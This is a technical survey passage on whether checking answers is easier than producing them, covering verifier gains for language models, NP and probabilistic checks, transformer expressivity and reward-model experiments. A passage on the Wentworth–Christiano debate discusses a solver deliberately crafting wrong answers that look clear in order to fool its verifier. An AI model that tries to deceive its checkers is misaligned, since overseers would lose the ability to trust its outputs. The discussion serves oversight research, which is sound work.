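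A difference of this size greatly affects verifier gain. Suppose two solvers are each right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers from both. The gain is 21 points with a TNR of 0.68 and 2 points with a TNR of 0.17. An experimenter could find a difference like this between two equally checkable tasks if a weak model wrote the candidates for one and a strong model wrote the candidates for the other.

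Wrong answers from weak solvers often contain errors that are easy to spot. For example, one problem in the study asks for the probability that two people, each choosing at random from the first six primes, get an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that the sum is odd if exactly one of them chooses 2, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. GPT-4.1-mini searched about 99,000 wrong answers for such surface errors, defined as self-contradictions, basic mistakes of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. These errors were less frequent in the wrong answers of stronger solvers. When strong solvers are wrong, they tend to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

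Shared mistakes could contribute too. If strong solvers fail mainly where a problem has one tempting wrong answer, a verifier that solves the problem again may reach the same answer, which makes *m* large. This would fit Lu and colleagues' finding that verifiers accept more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resemble their own.

The source of the candidates also matters in at least one factual task. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether language models can detect made-up citations. Three models caught between 92% and 100% of 60 adversarial entries, but only 66% to 73% of 90 entries written by GPT-5.1. A benchmark with only adversarial entries would have made false citations look easy for models to detect.

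### The link between solving and verifying skill

Averaged over all problems, models that are better at solving also have higher balanced accuracy as verifiers. The relation is nearly linear in mathematics and knowledge, but it changes among problems of similar difficulty.

On problems of medium difficulty (scores between 0.4 and 0.5), solving and verifying ability rise together, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems (scores between 0.1 and 0.3), verifiers' balanced accuracy stops improving at about 0.65 even as solving improves. On the easiest problems, models that solve equally well can differ as verifiers. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solve nearly all mathematics problems with scores above 0.9, yet their balanced accuracy differs by about 0.1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to some models being better at noticing subtle errors, which solving ability doesn't measure.

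A strong verifier therefore helps most on problems of medium difficulty. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved accuracy by similar amounts, never more than about 10 points, on very easy and very hard mathematics problems and on answers from strong solvers. A domain could seem unsuited to verification simply because its benchmark is too easy or too hard for the models in the study.

### Why knowledge questions gained as well

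Zhou and colleagues also filtered each solver's answers with GPT-4o and measured how often the remaining answers were correct. Weak and medium solvers improved most. On mathematics problems with scores between 0.7 and 0.8, filtering cut the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5, a reduction of 75.7%. This is a favourable case, since filtering mostly closed 30–50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger solver across whole datasets.

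The same pattern held on MMLU-Pro. This seems to conflict with the view that knowledge tasks gain little. That view is based on the small gains Lu and colleagues found on CSQA, GPQA and MMLU, and on the earlier finding by Song and colleagues that models could not improve their own factual recall.

Part of the conflict may come from labeling MMLU-Pro as "knowledge". It covers 14 disciplines, and many of its questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering require calculation. A verifier can find an error in a calculation without knowing any facts the solver didn't. Results for the law or history questions alone would be better evidence about recall.

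The relation between solver and verifier also differs. GPT-4o was checking other models' answers, many of them from much weaker models, and may simply have known more than they did. A verifier that knows more than the solver can accept mostly correct answers without any skill at checking beyond its ability to answer the questions. Suppose a solver gets half of a set of ten-option questions right, and a verifier that would get 70% right answers each question itself and accepts the solver's answer when the two match. If all the questions are equally hard and the two models make their mistakes independently, 95% of the accepted answers are right. With four options, the figure is 88%.

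Real gains are much smaller because models tend to fail on the same questions, but the calculation shows that filtering can work well on a task where checking is no easier than solving. The improvement on MMLU-Pro is compatible with the claim that judging a fact takes the same knowledge as producing it, as long as the verifier has more of that knowledge or makes different mistakes. Lu and colleagues also averaged over many verifiers, some of them small, so their low figures for knowledge tasks don't rule out large gains from a strong verifier.

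### What a fair comparison of tasks needs

An experiment needs at least three controls to show that a difference in verification advantage comes from the tasks. Solver accuracy should match across tasks, preferably problem by problem, because two datasets with the same average accuracy can contain very different mixtures of easy and impossible problems. The same solvers should produce the candidate answers for every task, and the verifier should have the same relationship to those solvers throughout, so that self-verification on one task isn't compared with cross-verification on another. Right and wrong answers should be balanced, ideally within each problem, or the experimenter should report the true positive and true negative rates separately.

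Zhou and colleagues come fairly close to this. They used the same 15 solvers in each domain, balanced the candidates where they could, and reported results for the same difficulty band, 0.7 to 0.8, which contained 181 mathematics, 154 knowledge and 97 reasoning problems. But they used these bands to check that their findings held in each domain, not to rank the domains. A ranking would also have to allow for guessing, because a solver that knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest scores 70% on average, the same as a solver that finds 70% of the answers to open questions.

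*Hard2Verify* (2025) controls for the source of the answers by having three models judge the individual steps of their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. The two shares would be equal if the models had accepted every step, so they must have rejected more wrong steps than right ones. However, the study covers only mathematics, and the shares depend on how many steps were wrong.

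*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) uses one solver, GPT-4o-mini, to write five candidate answers per problem in four domains, including logic puzzles and factual questions. It separates easy from hard problems in two of the domains, but a hard puzzle may not be as hard for GPT-4o-mini as a hard mathematics problem. The study is about when to use a cheap verifier and when to use an expensive one, so it doesn't compare checking with solving.

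*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) instead controls for the support that a candidate answer already has within the model. It compares four formal domains that differ in how much easier checking is than solving. In the domain with the easiest check, where the model can test a logical formula clause by clause, 12 models adopted the supplied answer 93–100% of the time. The paper presents this as evidence that an easy check can be available to a model without determining what the model decides.

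## Short certificates in complexity theory

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, gives the most exact account of why checking can be easier than solving. Lu and colleagues use it to explain why checking helps on Sudoku and 3SAT. The theory's claims are narrower than they first appear, and some are still conjectures.

### Problems with short certificates

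Complexity theorists mostly study decision problems, whose answer is yes or no, such as "Can this Sudoku be completed?" A verifier in this theory is a fixed procedure that receives the problem together with a proposed piece of evidence, the certificate. Stephen Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, defines the class NP through such verifiers. A problem belongs to NP if there is a number *k* and a fast checking procedure *R* such that, for every input *w*,

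the answer for *w* is yes ⇔ some certificate *y*, no longer than |*w*|^*k*, passes the check *R*(*w*, *y*)

Here |*w*| is the length of the input. "Fast" means polynomial time, meaning that for some constant *c*, the procedure takes at most *n*^*c* + *c* steps on any input of length *n*. So every input whose answer is yes must have a fairly short certificate that passes the check, and an input whose answer is no must have none that passes. The definition doesn't specify how to find *y*.

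3SAT is the standard example. With the variables renamed, Cook's sample formula is

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (a or not b or d) and (not a or not c or not d)

Setting a and b to true and c and d to false satisfies the formula. A verifier can confirm this by finding one true item in each clause, which takes at most three look-ups per clause however many variables there are. A solver who tries every assignment has 16 to check here, but would have about 10^30 with 100 variables.

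The Hamiltonian cycle problem is to decide whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. The certificate is the trip, written as a list of points. A verifier checks that the list contains each point once and that a link joins each point to the next.

A language model usually has to find such an assignment or trip, not just say whether one exists. Theorists call this the search problem. For 3SAT, a fast method for answering the yes-or-no question would also solve the search problem. A solver could set the first variable to true and use the method to check whether the rest of the formula can still be satisfied. If it can't, the solver would set the variable to false instead, then move on to the next one.

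### Theorems and conjectures

The class P contains the decision problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a verifier can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. 3SAT and the Hamiltonian cycle problem are NP-complete, which means they are in NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for either would yield one for every problem in NP.

The claim that finding a satisfying assignment is fundamentally harder than checking one depends on the conjecture P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that the question was still open on 28 November 2026 and that most computer scientists believe the conjecture. Anthropic's claimed proof of a related statement about polynomials, from the same month, does not resolve P versus NP, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough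 In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains.

Lu and colleagues go further and write that Sudoku and 3SAT "require exponential solving time". Even P ≠ NP would not imply this, because some functions, such as 2^√*n*, grow faster than every polynomial but more slowly than any exponential. The claim that 3SAT takes exponential time is a separate conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is now in doubt. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had found a subexponential method. A proof-checking program has confirmed the argument, but Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* notes that this does not replace review by specialists, which two of the hypothesis's original authors are helping to lead. By 7 November Anthropic had also claimed a refutation, and *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported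 that the experts had yet to rule. If the result holds, 3SAT may still have no polynomial-time method, and checking an assignment remains as easy as before.

### Growth and the worst case

All these statements describe how the work needed for the hardest inputs grows with input size, so they imply little about any particular input. Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* quotes the complexity theorist Ryan Williams as saying that people solve satisfiability problems "all the time in practice", although the worst cases remain hard. Cook notes that even if P ≠ NP, every problem in NP might have a fast method that works on most inputs.

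An example from Lu and colleagues' own 3SAT dataset illustrates the difference. It has four variables and six clauses:

(not c or not b or d) and (d or not b or not c) and (d or a or c) and (not c or d or a) and (b or not a or d) and (c or d or not b)

Every clause contains d, so setting d to true satisfies the formula whatever values the other variables have. Eight of the 16 assignments work, so a solver that guesses at random is right half the time. The fact that 3SAT is NP-complete has no bearing on how hard this formula is.

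The theory applies even less directly to ordinary Sudoku. There are finitely many 9 × 9 puzzles, so in principle a table could list all their solutions, and solving any puzzle would take no more than a fixed amount of work. Claims about how that work grows apply only to a version of Sudoku whose grid can be arbitrarily large.

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. Cook gives the example of a program that needs *n*^100 steps, which nobody could run even for *n* = 10. Membership in NP therefore shows that checking time grows at most polynomially with input size, but not that a given check is fast.

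### Yes is often easier to certify than no

The definition of NP requires short certificates only for yes answers. For example, a satisfying assignment proves that a formula can be satisfied. Proving that a formula can't be satisfied requires ruling out every assignment. Sometimes a short argument does this, as when a few clauses contradict one another, but no known kind of certificate is short for every unsatisfiable formula.

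Most theorists think that unsatisfiable formulas do not all have short certificates of unsatisfiability. Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class coNP, and the conjecture is that NP ≠ coNP. Cook states it as the claim that no formal proof system has short proofs of all tautologies, which are formulas true under every assignment. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is a tautology, so a short proof of the negation would certify that the formula is unsatisfiable. The conjecture implies P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a fast algorithm would settle both the yes and the no cases without any certificate.

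Rejecting a candidate is different from showing that a problem has no solution. A verifier can quickly reject a wrong assignment by pointing to one false clause, but this shows only that this assignment fails. If a solver claims that a formula has no satisfying assignment, there is no assignment to test. Lu and colleagues made sure that all their synthetic problems had a solution, so a correct answer in their study never had to take this form.

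The same difficulty arises with claims that a solution is the best possible. A 90 km route proves that a route under 100 km exists, but not that there is no 80 km route.

Some problems have short certificates for both yes and no answers. A factor proves that a number is composite. Proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of computation, but John Cook explains in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that the computation can produce a certificate that others can check quickly. He also gives the example of linear programming, which seeks the best value of a quantity under linear constraints. Its solution methods can supply a certificate that a solution is optimal. Whether a claim such as "there is no better solution" has a short certificate therefore depends on the mathematics of the problem and can't be determined from the claim's wording.

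### An answer may certify nothing

A completed Sudoku grid is both the answer and the certificate, as is a satisfying assignment for a 3SAT formula. But a bare final answer to a competition problem, such as 204, includes no evidence that it is right, so a verifier without a reference answer has to work through the problem or check a derivation.

A solver can often answer the same question with or without a certificate. When asked whether 8,633 is composite, it can reply "yes", which proves nothing, or "yes, it is 89 × 97", which anyone can confirm with one multiplication. The factorization makes the second answer easy to check, although the question did not require it.

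Often a verifier can use an answer to check only some of the problem's requirements. Suppose the task is to find the smallest positive integer with exactly 12 divisors, and the candidate answer is 60. A verifier can list the divisors of 60 and count 12, but it still has to rule out the 59 smaller numbers, and the answer does not help with that. The answer to a counting problem helps even less, because it does not include the objects counted.

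A written solution helps more than a bare number, but it isn't a certificate in the complexity-theory sense either unless a fast procedure can confirm it. A formal proof meets this requirement because a program can check each step against fixed rules. An ordinary solution in English leaves out steps and relies on the reader to interpret the rest, and the definition of NP does not determine whether it is easy to check. GSM8K and AIME problems therefore count as having no short certificate in general.

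### A random check for matrix products

Lu and colleagues contrast Sudoku and 3SAT with matrix multiplication, where they say verification "offers no such shortcut". They are right if they mean a drop from exponential to polynomial time, because multiplying matrices already takes polynomial time. But verifying a matrix product has a well-known shortcut of another kind, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

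Take the matrices

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

and suppose a solver claims that their product is

C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]

The true last entry is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, so the claim is false. Instead of recomputing the product, the verifier picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones, and compares A(B*r*) with C*r*. If C really is the product, the two results are equal for every *r*. There are four possible vectors:

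| *r* | B*r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

The vector (1, 0) misses the error because it multiplies the second column, which contains the wrong entry, by zero. The vector (1, 1) detects the error because it includes that column.

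Half the vectors *r* reveal the error here, and at least half do so for a wrong product of any size. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which applies the check to products supplied by a language model, gives a short proof. Let D = AB − C, and suppose the entry of D in row *j* and column *k* is not zero. Fix all coordinates of *r* except the *k*-th. Changing that coordinate from 0 to 1 changes the *j*-th entry of D*r* by a nonzero amount, so at most one of the two values can make the entry zero. The verifier therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2.

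Each trial uses a fresh random vector, so *k* trials all miss the error with probability at most 2^−*k*. In the terms used for language-model verifiers, the check has a true positive rate of 1, and it rejects any given wrong product with probability at least 1 − 2^−*k*, which exceeds 0.999 for ten trials. The verifier must choose the vectors after the solver has committed to an answer, because a solver who knew the verifier would use (1, 0) could put wrong entries in the second column undetected.

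The savings grow with the size of the matrices. The usual method of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications, while one trial takes *n*². Multiplying a matrix by a vector of zeros and ones requires only additions, so only the step from B*r* to A(B*r*) involves multiplication. For *n* = 1,000, that is a million multiplications instead of a billion. Twenty trials would still take only a fiftieth of the multiplications in the full calculation, and would miss an error less than one time in a million.

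Lu and colleagues used 4 × 4 matrices, for which the full product takes 64 multiplications and one trial takes 16. Four trials therefore take as many multiplications as the full product, and can still miss an error one time in 16. A verifier can do somewhat better by drawing the entries of *r* from 0 to 99, because at most one of the hundred values can then leave the error undetected. One such trial takes 48 multiplications and misses an error at most 1% of the time. So their statement is wrong for matrix products in general, but the shortcut helps very little on the problems they used.

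This asymmetry may eventually be better established than the one for 3SAT. Some methods of matrix multiplication are faster than the usual one, and for decades nobody knew how much faster they could get. If the work could fall almost to *n*², checking would have almost no advantage. OpenAI claimed in November 2026 to have proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). If the proof is correct, checking a large product necessarily takes less work than computing it in the proof's model of arithmetic, whether or not P = NP.

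### Proofs that a verifier need not read in full

Freivalds' check works because a random vector combines many entries, so a single wrong entry is likely to affect the result. Probabilistically checkable proofs apply a related idea to certificates for every problem in NP.

Spot checks work poorly on an ordinary certificate. Suppose an assignment satisfies 999 of a formula's 1,000 clauses. A verifier that picks ten clauses at random will find the false one only 1% of the time. To make spot checks work, the prover has to write the proof in a longer, redundant form, somewhat like the codes that protect data from transmission errors. If the claim is false, many of the possible spot checks will then fail, whatever the prover writes.

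The PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, states that every yes answer to a problem in NP has a proof of polynomial length that a verifier can check by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The verifier always accepts a correct proof. If the claim is false, it rejects any purported proof with probability at least 1/2, and repeating the check reduces the chance of error, as in Freivalds' method.

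The guarantee depends on the special format, which a language model's written solution doesn't have. One wrong step in a long argument may leave every other step looking sound, so a verifier that samples a few steps can easily miss it. The theorem also covers only claims that already have a certificate, so it does not provide short proofs of unsatisfiability.

### Is checking easier in general?

People often cite P versus NP as a reason to think that checking is easier than solving in general. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that this reasoning is circular, because NP consists of problems whose solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP would show that some of these problems are hard to solve, but we could not infer from this that checking is easier than solving for problems outside NP. Cook makes the compatible point that a fast method for NP problems would help with designing aircraft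 wings or composing music only to the extent that someone could find an efficient procedure for recognising a good result.

Wentworth's counterexample involves computer programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, since it can just print a single word and stop. But Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly decide whether a program halts for every program. Running a program until it stops confirms that it halts, but there is no general limit on how long this takes, and the run never ends if the program doesn't halt.

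In this example, the solver may choose any program, however simple, while the verifier has to judge whatever program it receives. The same was true of the earlier example of drawing two graphs that differ in structure. But for a fixed yes-or-no question, the verifier can always solve the question itself, so checking need not be harder than solving.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that someone who delegates work does not have to judge every possible case. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to verify, but you can ask for a taller one. Similarly, suppose you ask for a program that halts and receive one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic. Such a contradiction is hard to rule out, but you can reject the program and ask for another without settling the question.

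Christiano's verifier rejects many right answers (a low true positive rate) in order to reject nearly all wrong ones (a high true negative rate). Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 20% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. The verifier then accepts about one candidate in eight, and about 97% of the accepted answers are right. The solver therefore needs more attempts, and the method fails if the solver rarely produces a right answer that is also clear.

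Wentworth responded that a solver may be trying to fool the verifier. Such a solver would look for wrong answers that appear clear, and asking again would not help because the verifier wouldn't know that anything was wrong. If the solver raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 1% to 20%, the verifier in the example would accept right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdict would provide no information. He argued that in software security, for example, writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure.

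Christiano agreed that verifying arbitrary software is hard, since a defender has to examine every place where an attacker might get in. But he argued that a correct report of a particular flaw is usually easy to confirm, so other AI systems could search for flaws and people could check their reports. He asked for an example of a flaw that is hard to confirm even after someone reports it. Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples is weak evidence, because people would usually fail to notice such flaws even if they were common. Christiano answered that people can look for them. He had looked at some results from a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

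The security example has the same asymmetry as satisfiability. A working attack is a certificate that a program is insecure, but there is no matching certificate of security in the absence of reported attacks. Christiano's proposal makes claims of insecurity easier to use, but a verifier that needs to establish security must either trust that the search for attacks was thorough or require software written so that its security can be proved.

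Wentworth's example shows that checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Christiano's reply shows that the difficulty of the general problem need not matter if the verifier can insist on clear cases. It does not show that every task has clear cases, or that a verifier can always tell a clear case from a convincing imitation.

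## Why a short certificate may not help a trained model

Lu and colleagues attribute the larger gains on Sudoku and 3SAT to the short certificates of these puzzles. Membership in NP guarantees only that a fast procedure for checking a certificate exists. For the certificate to help a language model, some setting of the model's weights must also be able to carry out that procedure, training must have produced such a setting, and the model must run the procedure reliably when a prompt asks for a verdict.

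Some theoretical work assumes a perfect verifier. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) compares certain language tasks to NP problems and treats the context that settles the answer as the certificate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* attempts is about 1 − e^(−*pk*), or 92% for *p* = 2% and 128 attempts. But a user receives a correct answer that often only if the verifier always picks it out.

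Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, prove that generating a text can be NP-hard even when checking it is easy. They use the knapsack problem, in which a solver must choose numbers from a list that add up to a given total. They also show how much a verifier can help if it can tell, after each token, whether the text so far can still become a correct answer. In their simplest example, the only correct answer is a string of *D* zeros, and the generator picks each digit at random from 0 and 1. On average, writing whole strings and checking each one takes *D* × 2^*D* calls to the generator, while checking after every digit takes 2*D*. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

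However, a certificate doesn't provide a verifier for unfinished answers. In the knapsack problem, anyone can add up a finished selection, but deciding whether an unfinished one can still reach the total is NP-hard. Botta and colleagues' theory also assumes that the verifier never errs, and they expect a trained verifier to be less accurate on text unlike its training data.

### What a transformer can compute

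Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a fixed number of layers and then output the next token. A model that answers immediately gets one pass through these layers, however long the problem is. If it writes out its reasoning first, it gets another pass for each token and can use what it has already written.

Earlier research had shown that without written steps, a transformer can decide only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the length of the input, but the number of layers may not. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer gains from *t* written steps on an input of length *n*. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they prove that

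TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²)

TIME(*t*) contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can decide in about *t* steps. CoT(*t*) contains those that some transformer can decide with *t* written steps, and A ⊆ B means that every problem in A is also in B.

The left half holds because a transformer can imitate the machine, writing one token for each step. The hard part is recovering what the machine last wrote at its current position, since the transformer's only memory is the text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how the transformer can do this. It adds up the machine's earlier movements to find the machine's current position, looks for the most recent step when the machine was there, and reads the symbol written at that step.

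| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What transformers can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need very little memory, proportional to log *n* |
| About *n* | Everything a machine with a fixed amount of memory can decide in one reading, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² time |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The last row means that the transformer architecture does not prevent a model from checking certificates. Checking a certificate takes polynomial time, so for every problem in NP, some transformer can do it with polynomially many written steps. If P ≠ NP, no transformer limited to polynomially many steps can solve 3SAT on all inputs, so the asymmetry between checking and solving also holds for transformers.

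The usual examples need far fewer steps than this. A circuit can check a 3SAT assignment by looking up the value of every variable, testing all the clauses at once, and then testing whether they all passed. The number of layers stays the same however many clauses there are, so this check is in TC⁰. Checking a filled Sudoku grid is also in TC⁰, because a circuit can simultaneously compare all pairs of cells that must differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can decide everything in TC⁰ without writing out steps if the list of numbers representing each token may grow polynomially with the input. Such a transformer could check these answers in a single pass.

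A certificate may help even with problems in P if the model answers immediately. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that, under standard conjectures, such a model cannot decide in general whether a network of one-way links has a route from one point to another. But if the candidate answer includes the route, the model only has to check that each link exists, which a circuit of fixed depth can do.

When a check does need written steps, it may not need many. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with *T* steps can compute anything a circuit with *T* gates can.

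All these results concern the best possible weights. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use a slightly altered network design and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. Most importantly, the proofs do not show whether training would ever produce the required weights. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating such results to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge.

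### Learning to check without learning to solve

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested whether a model can learn a check from examples. They study reward models, which give each answer a score that should be higher for better answers. An explicit reward model is a language model with a small added unit that outputs the score. An implicit reward model has no such unit. Its score depends on how much more probable the answer has become during training:

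score = *β* ln(*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*))

Here *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the trained model gives answer *y* to problem *x*, *π*₀ is the same probability before training, and *β* is a positive constant. Both types are trained on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to score the right one higher.

An implicit reward model can still write answers, and raising the score of a right answer makes the model more likely to write it. Some researchers therefore suspected that such a model must learn to solve a task in order to check it. Razin and colleagues prove that it need not, because an answer's score depends on the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before, not on the size of either. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving a right answer before training. If training multiplies the probability of every right answer by ten, and all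 the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one by *β* ln 10. The model then ranks answers perfectly, but its chance of giving a right answer is still only about one in 100 million. In general, right answers can outscore wrong ones by a margin *δ* even if their total probability grows by no more than a factor of exp(*δ*/*β*).

The theorem shows that such a set of probabilities exists, but not that training finds it. The team ran the experiment on the Hamiltonian cycle problem with Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They created each network by joining ten points in a random round trip, then adding each of the other possible links with probability 0.2. Each example paired a right answer, which lists the points in an order that forms a Hamiltonian cycle, with a wrong answer, which lists them in an order that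 doesn't. The team trained the models on 1,000 of these examples and tested them on another 200.

On the test networks, the explicit model ranked 98.0% of the pairs correctly and the implicit model 99.3%, averaged over three runs. When the implicit model then wrote one answer for each network, none was a Hamiltonian cycle, even for the networks it had trained on. The explicit model outputs only scores, so this test did not apply to it. Results were similar for networks with 8 or 12 points.

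A fairly small model can thus learn a useful check from 1,000 examples. It did so without writing out its reasoning, which fits the theory that a single pass can be enough. But ranking a right answer above a wrong one is easier than judging a single answer. The networks have about 17 of the 45 possible links. If the wrong answers are random orders, each has, on average, only about four of the ten links it needs. A model that tested four links in each answer would then rank about 99% of the pairs correctly. So the high scores don't show that the models would notice a single missing link in an otherwise valid answer.

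The model failed to write a cycle because it had not learned to search. The problem is NP-complete, but that has little to do with the failure, since a simple search program finds a cycle in a ten-point network almost instantly.

Another experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that models can learn a narrower rule than intended. They trained reward models to prefer replies that agree with a statement, such as "yes" and "sure", over replies that disagree, such as "no" and "never". When they reworded the replies with phrases such as "certainly" and "not really", the implicit models were extremely inaccurate, while the explicit ones made no mistakes. A model trained to recognise valid cycles might likewise fail if the answers came in a different format.

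### Four-by-four Sudoku

Song and colleagues tested whether models can check Sudoku answers without further training, using 288 puzzles on a 4 × 4 grid, each with a unique solution. Every row, column and 2 × 2 block must contain the digits 1 to 4. The solvers and verifiers were base models given four worked examples in the prompt. Each model wrote 128 answers to every puzzle and gave one verdict on each answer, reasoning in writing for both tasks.

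The verification prompt stated the rules and gave a worked example that checked the given digits one at a time, then the rows, columns and blocks. The models therefore didn't have to work out the checking procedure themselves. The table shows how much their accuracy changed when they kept only the answers they had judged correct.

| Model | Solver accuracy (%) | GV-gap (points) | Accuracy after filtering (%) |
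|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 0.66 | −0.09 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 2.09 | −0.07 | 2.02 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.82 | 16.99 | 25.81 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 2.02 | 1.23 | 3.25 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.68 | 5.50 | 7.18 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.63 | −0.84 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.86 | −0.86 | 0.00 |

Only large models became noticeably more accurate, but Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B became less accurate despite their size. Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 points, although it solved puzzles about as often as Llama-3 70B.

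The small models' low accuracy as solvers doesn't explain their lack of improvement. If all the puzzles were equally hard, 128 attempts by Qwen-2 7B would include a correct grid about 93% of the time. A program that applied the rules would then raise the model's accuracy from 2% to 93%, but using the model's own verdicts did not raise it at all. Even Qwen-2 72B was far from applying the rules reliably. On the same assumption, its figures imply it was only about 3.6 times as likely to accept a correct grid as a wrong one. A verifier that good would still have raised the 7B model's accuracy by about 5 points.

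Most of these models did improve on GSM8K, whose answers generally have no short certificate. Qwen-2 7B gained 2.4 points there when it reasoned before giving a verdict of correct or incorrect. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' pre-training data included checks of mathematics but not of Sudoku, so only the more capable models can work out how to check a Sudoku. This explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and training a small model on examples of Sudoku checks would test it directly. The 512-token limit may also have contributed, because each check has to cover a total of 12 rows, columns and blocks as well as the given digits.

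Song and colleagues chose Sudoku because solving its generalised form is NP-hard while checking is easy, but that contrast does not apply to a grid of fixed size. On a 4 × 4 grid, a verifier has to compare 56 pairs of cells and confirm the given digits. There are only 288 valid grids of this size, and a program can solve any of these puzzles instantly. Complexity theory therefore gives no reason to expect a large verification advantage on this test.

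### Newer models and larger problems

These models are now old, and current ones solve small Sudoku puzzles much more easily. In *MathConstraint* (2026), a benchmark of combinatorial problems, most models score 100 on Sudoku, so a verifier cannot improve their results. Lu and colleagues found gains on Sudoku and 3SAT, which suggests that some newer models can use a check on small instances.

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) asked models whether formulas can be satisfied. When unsatisfiable formulas had relatively few clauses per variable, models recognised fewer of them as the number of variables grew, with sharp drops from 25 variables onwards. Reasoning models, including GPT-5 and o3-mini, did better than general-purpose ones but also got worse with size. Many general-purpose models failed almost completely on the larger of these formulas because they tend to answer that a formula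 is satisfiable.

That study tests solving, not checking, because an unsatisfiable formula comes with no assignment to check. The models that failed there could still be good at checking a given assignment.

*SATQuest* (2025) bears more directly on checking, because a solver that works through a formula in writing repeatedly tests clauses against the values it has chosen, as it would when checking a certificate. The paper examines the errors of three reasoning models, o3-mini, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. One error category covers invented steps, such as claiming that a clause is satisfied when it is not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the errors, and a person reviewed 10% of the cases. More written reasoning gives a model room to carry out a check, but a written report of a check doesn't prove that the model performed it.

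Models may also ignore a check they could perform. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, they nearly always adopted the supplied answer even though they could test the formula clause by clause.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning before the verdict helps, though it comes from GSM8K. Song and colleagues compared written reasoning with a quick verdict based on the probability of the word "Correct". With quick verdicts, Qwen-1.5 14B's results ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 2.4, depending on the cut-off used to filter answers. When the model reasoned first, it gained about 2 points with every prompt and cut-off.

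In recent work outside NP problems, small models are still worse verifiers than larger ones. In *Blind Spots* (2026), an AI agent performs tasks by typing commands into a computer, and a program grades the result. Given enough attempts, small models completed many of these tasks, but they were much worse than GLM-5.2, a larger model, at choosing the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B.

None of these studies directly measures how well current models check certificates as problems grow. An experiment could do this by giving a model a formula and an assignment and asking only whether the assignment satisfies the formula, while varying the number of clauses and the permitted length of reasoning. Each wrong assignment should fail just one clause, so that a partial check could miss the error.

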